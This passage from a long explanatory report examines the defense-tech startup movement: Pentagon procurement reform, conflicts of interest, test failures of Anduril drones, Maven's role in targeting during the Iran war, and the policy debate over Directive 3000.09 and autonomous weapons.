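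The established contractors have had bad experiences with fixed prices. Boeing partly blames its fixed-price contract for delays to the new presidential jets, on which it has lost more than $2 billion, and Northrop's chief executive has said that such contracts make no sense for development. Studies have suggested that fixed prices suit production better than development, according to Defense One's *Unveiling acquisition overhaul, Hegseth tells industry to get with the program* (2025). The movement can reply that Boeing promised a price for something the government had specified and nobody had yet built, while a product company decides what to build and sets a price once the product works. That reply is fair as long as the company does finish development before it sets the price.

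The product model has two weaknesses of its own. First, the company in the example has spent $60 million and has to sell 150 drones to essentially one customer, so it has a strong reason to lobby, hire former officials and talk up the threat the drone is meant to counter. Cost-plus contractors do all of this too, but they usually have a contract before they spend the money.

The other weakness is that the buyer may not know what the product costs to make. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires companies to certify their costs when they negotiate large contracts without competition, but it exempts commercial products. A weapon can sometimes qualify as commercial if its maker developed it entirely with private money and has sold it competitively, in substantial quantities, to several foreign governments. In the example, the Pentagon might still pay $1 million for the thousandth drone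 without learning that it cost $0.6 million to make.

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 spare parts sold by TransDigm, an aerospace supplier, and found excess profits on 46 of them. Many of the sales fell below the threshold at which a supplier must certify its costs. TransDigm refunded about $16 million. Anduril says that acquisition rules impose heavy burdens "while offering no meaningful benefits to government customers" (National Association of Manufacturers' *How Anduril Is Transforming Defense Technology*). That may be true of some rules, but it is hard to defend for cost disclosure when no competitor keeps the price down.

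### What became policy

The movement's first big victory came in court. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army, which was about to hire a contractor to develop a new version of its intelligence software. Palantir already sold a product that it said could do the job, and it argued that the 1994 law required the Army to check. A judge agreed that October and blocked the Army from awarding the contract until it did. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. The ruling gave Palantir a chance to compete but did not order the Army to buy anything. In 2019 the Army chose Palantir over Raytheon for a version of the program worth more than $800 million.

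On November 7, 2025, Hegseth told defense executives to invest their own money or take their business elsewhere. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, released with the speech, repeats the count of 51 primes shrinking to 5 and contains much of what the movement had asked for:

- Officials must look first for a commercial product, then try to modify an existing one, and develop something new only if both fail.
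- "Portfolio acquisition executives" will each run a group of related programs and can move money and trade requirements between them. The services have two years to transfer their programs, as Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (2025) explains. Acquisition Talk had criticized Anduril's manifesto for leaving out this very idea.
- Programs should keep two competing suppliers into initial production. The rule applies only "where affordable and appropriate", and the services can waive it.
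- The Pentagon will give companies bigger and longer contracts so that they invest in factories.

The strategy also proposes to cut back the Truth in Negotiations Act, on the theory that market pressure will control costs. Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, a think tank, disagrees, warning in March 2025 that without special accounting standards the government could not "meaningfully challenge contractors when they engage in overcharging" (quoted by Liang). Both could be right about different weapons. The Pentagon can compare prices when three companies sell similar drones, but not when only one sells a new submarine. The two-supplier rule, which has the most exceptions, therefore matters a great deal.

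Startups, investors and even prime contractors praised the strategy, but much of it is old. Schwartz (2026), a procurement specialist, points out that buying commercial products was already policy and that the Pentagon had tried portfolio management and longer terms for program managers before.

Congress wrote part of the program into the annual defense act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Agencies must now determine through market research that no suitable commercial product exists before buying a noncommercial one. The act also raised the threshold for certifying costs from $2.5 million to $10 million, according to Polsinelli's *FY2026 NDAA*, and an approval limit for sole-source (noncompetitive) contracts from $10 million to $100 million, according to Mondaq. Congress dropped some of the more disruptive ideas, including broader use of "other transactions", agreements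 exempt from many procurement rules.

The act may help defense tech most by exempting "nontraditional" contractors from all cost certification and from the Pentagon's rules on which costs it will pay. A company qualifies if it has gone a year without Pentagon work under the full cost-accounting standards. Those standards don't apply to commercial products or to fixed-price contracts won in competition, so a company that sells only in these ways can keep the status even when it is large and publicly traded.

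There is little evidence yet on whether the reforms work. GAO's 12-year average mostly reflects programs that began long before them. The Pentagon's earlier attempt to buy weapons faster is more informative. Since 2018 it has run some programs on a fast track that skips paperwork and is meant to finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs had entered the track with immature technology. Of the eight it examined this year, seven still had technology that needed more development.

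GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, compared the services' new plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans fell short on building weapons in small, repeated steps and on letting portfolio managers make trade-offs. GAO attributed this partly to the services' hesitancy to give managers that power, and partly to the difficulty of combining requirements, budgets and buying, which the Pentagon has long handled separately. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut the number of people who oversee weapons testing, which makes it harder to know whether the faster programs deliver weapons that work.

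### Who profits

Critics say the movement is motivated by profit. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, has criticized the established prime contractors for decades and now makes similar criticisms of the startups. In a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, the anthropologist Roberto González argued that venture capital's need for quick, large returns encourages companies to exaggerate what their products can do and the threat from China. He counted at least $53 billion in military and intelligence contracts for big tech firms between 2019 and 2022, but that figure is the most the contracts could pay, and most of it was for companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rather than startups.

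Glickman (2025), in *The War Over Defense Tech*, accepts much of the movement's complaint about the prime contractors but calls companies like Palantir and Anduril "instruments of financialization", better at raising share prices than at building things. She also disputes the movement's account of the original arsenal of democracy. The government planned and paid for much of it, and one wartime agency built about 30% of the plant capacity that American mobilization depended on. Cost-plus contracts date from the First World War, and the government used them heavily in the Second.

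Her most practical objection is lock-in. Palantir keeps its code closed, and a customer that organizes its data around the software will find it expensive to leave. Eric Robinson, a former Army officer, recalled that in the 2010s Palantir would recode incoming data "so you couldn't export it again". Sankar says only the older contractors have ever tried to own the government's data. In its manifesto, Anduril proposed open technical standards as a remedy, but also asked the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of demanding more rights over suppliers' data.

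There are several documented conflicts of interest:

- Michael Obadal went from a senior job at Anduril to under secretary of the Army, its second-highest civilian post. Before his confirmation, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him to sell his Anduril stock, which he had planned to keep.
- In June 2025 the Army commissioned Sankar and three other technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to advise it on technology. It said that they would stay out of matters involving their employers. Seven weeks later it signed the Palantir agreement worth up to $10 billion.
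- Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture firm that has invested in Anduril. The firm also backed Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker, about three months before the Pentagon announced a $620 million loan to it in November 2025. Representatives of Trump Jr. and the company said that he had no part in the loan.

These facts show that people with a stake in the companies, or close to someone with one, have influence over what the military buys, though not that anyone steered a contract. The primes have long had the same kind of ties, but a new company's stock can rise much faster on news of a contract.

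The Army's large agreements with Palantir and Anduril raise a related problem, because each lets the Army keep ordering from one supplier for ten years without a new competition for each order. The companies may well have won some of the underlying contracts in competition. Stephens complained in 2022 about single-bidder contracts, and Anduril asked the Pentagon in its manifesto to recompete large programs frequently.

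The companies reply that private investors take the risk. Luckey has argued since at least the early 2020s that companies should pay for development so that taxpayers don't have to, and Anduril's accounts support his argument. Weinberg reported in *Anduril Forecasts More Than $4 Billion in Sales, $1 Billion in Losses* that the company expected an operating loss of $1.2 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $4.3 billion, so it is not yet getting rich from its contracts. Palantir can't make this defense, because it is already very profitable. One private-equity executive defended such profits by saying that "if you want daily software upgrades, you gotta pay software margins" (quoted by Glickman).

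Anduril's investors can gain even while the company loses money. When its valuation doubled in May 2026, the $1 billion that Founders Fund had invested eleven months earlier became worth roughly $1.8 billion on paper, allowing for the new shares. In July, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reported discussions that would raise the valuation further. An investor can sometimes sell such a stake before the company earns any profit. The stake's value depends on how much people expect the Pentagon to buy, so a favorable policy or a contract with a high ceiling can enrich shareholders even if the contract itself loses money.

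The government is also taking back some of the risk. It has helped pay for Anduril's rocket-motor factory in Mississippi (ASDNews (2026)), and Hegseth's strategy proposes loans, loan guarantees and purchase guarantees to "de-risk" private investment. Anduril's agreement to develop a low-cost cruise missile could lead to a seven-year production contract if the tests succeed and Congress funds it, according to 256 Today's *Anduril selected for Pentagon’s low-cost cruise missile program*. Such guarantees may be the only way to get factories built before a war. But an investor with a guaranteed buyer bears less risk than one under the product model, so the Pentagon should expect a lower price.

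## What the weapons do, how they have performed and who decides to fire

The weapons' airframes, hulls and motors are fairly ordinary. The software is newer. It finds targets, steers the weapons and could choose what to attack if the military allowed it.

### From detection to strike

Suppose a hostile drone flies toward a base that uses Lattice. A typical engagement has six steps:

1. A radar picks up a moving object, and a camera turns to look at it.
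2. Lattice matches the two sensors' data and shows the object as a single track on a map.
3. Image-recognition software labels the object a probable drone, and Lattice flags it as a threat.
4. Lattice proposes a way to stop it, such as jamming its radio link or launching an interceptor.
5. A person approves the proposal, picks another or does nothing.
6. The interceptor steers itself to the target, and the sensors check whether it is gone.

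In *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), Schimpf says this job often takes three people today, one each for the radar, the camera and the trigger. He wants the software to suggest a response and then "automatically carry it out from there". He also says Anduril tries to avoid designs that would rule out more advanced autonomy later. The approval step is there because the military wants it, and a later version could run without it.

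Anduril has shown the first half of this chain working underwater. At Lanternfish, an exercise with Australia and Britain, a seabed sonar detected an uncrewed submarine and sent the track to Lattice. A Navy operator saw the track seconds later and could act on it, according to Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*.

Palantir's Maven Smart System works on a larger scale and usually more slowly. It combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, and its image recognition marks possible targets. An analyst confirms a target, the software suggests which aircraft or missile could hit it, and a commander approves the strike. Another unit then fires. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a 2024 contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five major commands.

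Maven mainly reduces the number of people needed for each target. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco found that with Maven, about 20 people in an Army corps could do the work that took roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people met that goal, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A person would still approve every strike, but with little time to check anything.

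Both systems need working communications, which an enemy will try to jam. Shield AI's Hivemind runs on the aircraft itself. It can navigate without GPS, avoid obstacles, coordinate with other drones and change its route without a pilot or a radio link. A drone running it can keep scouting after it loses contact, but whether it may also attack depends on what a person authorized beforehand.

### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

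Much of the public record of failures comes from two investigations of Anduril in November 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) covered a Navy exercise that May with 30 drone boats running Lattice. More than a dozen rejected their commands and stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, and crews were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril had misguided the military. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes their warning of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

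In TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'We Fail a Lot' hit piece* (2025), Luckey answered that the boats had correctly stopped after a faulty command. Stopping is a sensible default in an exercise, but in a war it would make the boats easy targets. His answer also doesn't address the sailors' complaint about what Anduril's staff had told them.

In August 2025, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed jet, before a planned test flight. The same month, an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

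Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of the company's Altius drones, which can carry cameras or explosives, crashed during Air Force tests at Eglin, in Florida, in November 2025. One nosedived into the ground from 8,000 feet. On the day of the tests, the Pentagon announced that it would buy up to $50 million worth of additional Altius drones.

Ukraine was a harder test for Anduril's drones. The company sent about 40 Ghosts, small reconnaissance helicopters, early in the war, and Russian jamming disrupted their navigation. It sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023, but Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they lost contact and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril concedes that both models struggled at first, and says jamming left many drones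 in Ukraine with hit rates of 10% to 15%. At those rates an army uses seven to ten drones for every hit, so destroying a target may be expensive even if each drone is cheap.

The later reports from Ukraine are better. Anduril delivered a redesigned Ghost X in December 2023. In 2025, a British-led international fund paid for a £30 million contract to send Ukraine more Altius drones, and Britain's defense ministry says the Ukrainian navy is satisfied with them. Luckey says Altius has destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Ukraine's armed forces won't discuss the drones' performance, so outsiders can't check his figure.

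Anduril generally defends its test failures by saying that it fails on purpose, early and often. In Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that it fixed one Altius fault and flew the drone successfully two days later. In *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), Schimpf accused the established contractors of "fighting dirty" by spreading bad news about a rival, as he says they once did to SpaceX.

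This defense is reasonable for Fury, which was still a prototype, but weaker for Altius, which Anduril had already described as battle-ready, sent to Ukraine and sold to Taiwan. The number of tests is also weak evidence of reliability without the number of failures, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed.

WIRED reported in March 2026 that an igniter misfired and burned the hand of an Anduril worker, whose rubber gloves were not rated for fire. Forbes reported in 2025 that Shield AI's V-BAT had partly severed a Navy service member's fingers during a test in 2024.

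### Orders and output since then

The military kept buying more despite this. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for drone wingmen to Anduril and to General Atomics, an older drone maker, but did not disclose the size of the contracts. It also contracted six companies, including Anduril and Shield AI, for the software that will fly the drones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen* reports that the Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000.

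| Anduril product | Plan or maximum | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Fury | Capacity of 150 aircraft a year, as of June 2026 | First aircraft from the Ohio plant on July 27, 2026 |
| Rocket motors | Mass production from July 1, 2025 | Not started a year later |
| Army command network | Up to $1.8 billion over five years | $162.8 million for the first period |

Anduril started making Fury in Ohio in March 2026, about four months ahead of its original schedule, and finished the first aircraft four months later, according to *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026). One aircraft isn't enough to confirm that the factory can build 150 a year. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported that by September Fury had flown beside F-35 fighters, but that crewed and uncrewed jets had not yet been shown working as a team. One of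 General Atomics' drone wingmen crashed after takeoff in April, according to *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (Defense One, 2026).

Anduril has had more trouble with its rocket motors. One exploded during a test in Mississippi on June 26, 2026, but nobody was hurt. According to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026), Anduril said its factory remained on schedule, but four people told WIRED that mass production had not begun. This delay may matter more than the drone crashes, because the motors go into the missiles whose shortage is central to the movement's argument.

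The Army's new command network, which runs on Lattice, has recovered from a bad start. In September 2025 an Army memo rated the prototype "very high risk", partly because the Army could not control what users saw or monitor what they did. Anduril says it corrected the flaws within weeks. The Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin in June 2026, after the two companies had built parallel systems for nearly a year. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in a desert test in July 2026, soldiers had to cool overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Army leaders still called the test a success. They have seen far more test data than the public has, and their choice is somewhat more credible because Anduril had to compete with Lockheed.

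### Maven in the war with Iran

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was Maven's largest known use. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that his forces were using AI to sift data but said that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

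On the first day, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. According to The New York Times, a preliminary American military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated data that still showed the building as part of a neighboring naval base.

Those reports attribute the error to the data and do not establish that Maven chose the school. But faster targeting makes this kind of error harder to catch, because an officer with many targets to approve has less time to notice that one is now a school. The same software could also help prevent such errors by checking every proposed target against current maps of schools and hospitals. By November, Palantir was emphasizing civilian protection, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links to the company's challenge in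 a divided Washington.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Senate's rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

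Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship from sudden attack can skip the review, and the deputy defense secretary can waive it in an emergency. Critics cited in The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* consider the approval rule a temporary safeguard that the speed of machine warfare could eliminate.

People disagree most about the word "appropriate". A commander might exercise judgment by approving every shot, or by sending 50 drones into an area for six hours with orders to sink any warship. American diplomats argued in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. That is true, since a ship's defensive gun must fire within seconds and a bomber crew may have hours to decide. But without a minimum level, the Pentagon can call almost any arrangement appropriate.

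Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap. If an operator picks a tank and the drone follows it, the drone counts as semi-autonomous. If the tank hides and the drone attacks another one instead, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, perhaps after only a small software change. The directive largely does not cover Maven because Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them.

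In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense act that would put more detail into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, shut it down and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
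- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- AI may never make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although the text doesn't ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft has no legal force unless it survives negotiations with the House and becomes law. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

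The Pentagon wants far more of these weapons. In April Hegseth told Congress he would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) says the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million. The article also suggests that the new command would field the group's work.

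Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had just created its own autonomous warfare command, and the Pentagon would not clarify whether Hegseth meant that one. The Senate committee proposed a bigger, four-star command for robotics. On June 29 Hegseth instead put nearly all uncrewed systems programs under one new office, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* reports. That office manages what the military buys. A command would also train the units that use the weapons and write their doctrine, so it would have more say over what "appropriate" means in practice.

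### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Luckey and Schimpf think autonomy will make American forces more precise and keep soldiers out of danger. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose effects their users can't predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking military objects such as tanks, in limited areas, for limited times and away from civilians. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty, and objects on principle to machines that reduce people to data and then kill them.

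Luckey often compares smart weapons with land mines, which can't distinguish a school bus from a Russian tank. Some old weapons are worse than smart ones, but an autonomous drone will often replace a weapon that a person aims. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since, so the averages are probably out of date. The drop in snow is more worrying, because an enemy will try to create conditions the software wasn't trained on.

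Software with a good average accuracy can also be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags if real targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 10 missile launchers and 990 other vehicles, and the software flags 95% of launchers but also 5% of everything else. It will flag 9 or 10 launchers and about 50 other vehicles, so roughly five out of six flags will be wrong. If the area held 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, only about one flag in 20 would be wrong. This is a stronger argument for the Red Cross's limits on where such weapons operate than for a complete ban.

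Schimpf says the commander who uses a weapon is accountable for what it does, and that nobody wants "full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies". The Red Cross objects that the commander may not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Criminal law also makes it harder to hold the commander accountable, because war crimes usually require intent or recklessness. A commander who reasonably trusted a well-tested weapon might not be guilty of any crime if it killed the wrong people. The records in the Senate draft would at least help investigators find out what went wrong.

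Schimpf's best argument is the need for speed. Frightened soldiers may have minutes to stop several incoming drones, and shooting down the wrong drone usually kills nobody. But in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crew that fired at the British jet had about a minute to decide. The case for speed is also weaker in attack, where the side that strikes first can often take longer to decide.

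Jammed radio links are the hardest problem for both sides. If every attack needs fresh approval, an enemy can stop the drones by jamming their radios. Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous drone that loses contact may still attack a target its operator has already picked, but it must not pick a new one. The Senate's requirement that operators be able to intervene is difficult to meet when the drone can't receive their commands.

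A commander could instead set limits before launch, such as allowing the drone to attack only warships, inside a marked area, for the next 30 minutes. This keeps a person's judgment in the attack, but that judgment becomes less reliable as time passes. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in 30 minutes and 90 in six hours, so it could enter an area that was empty at launch before the drone chooses its target.
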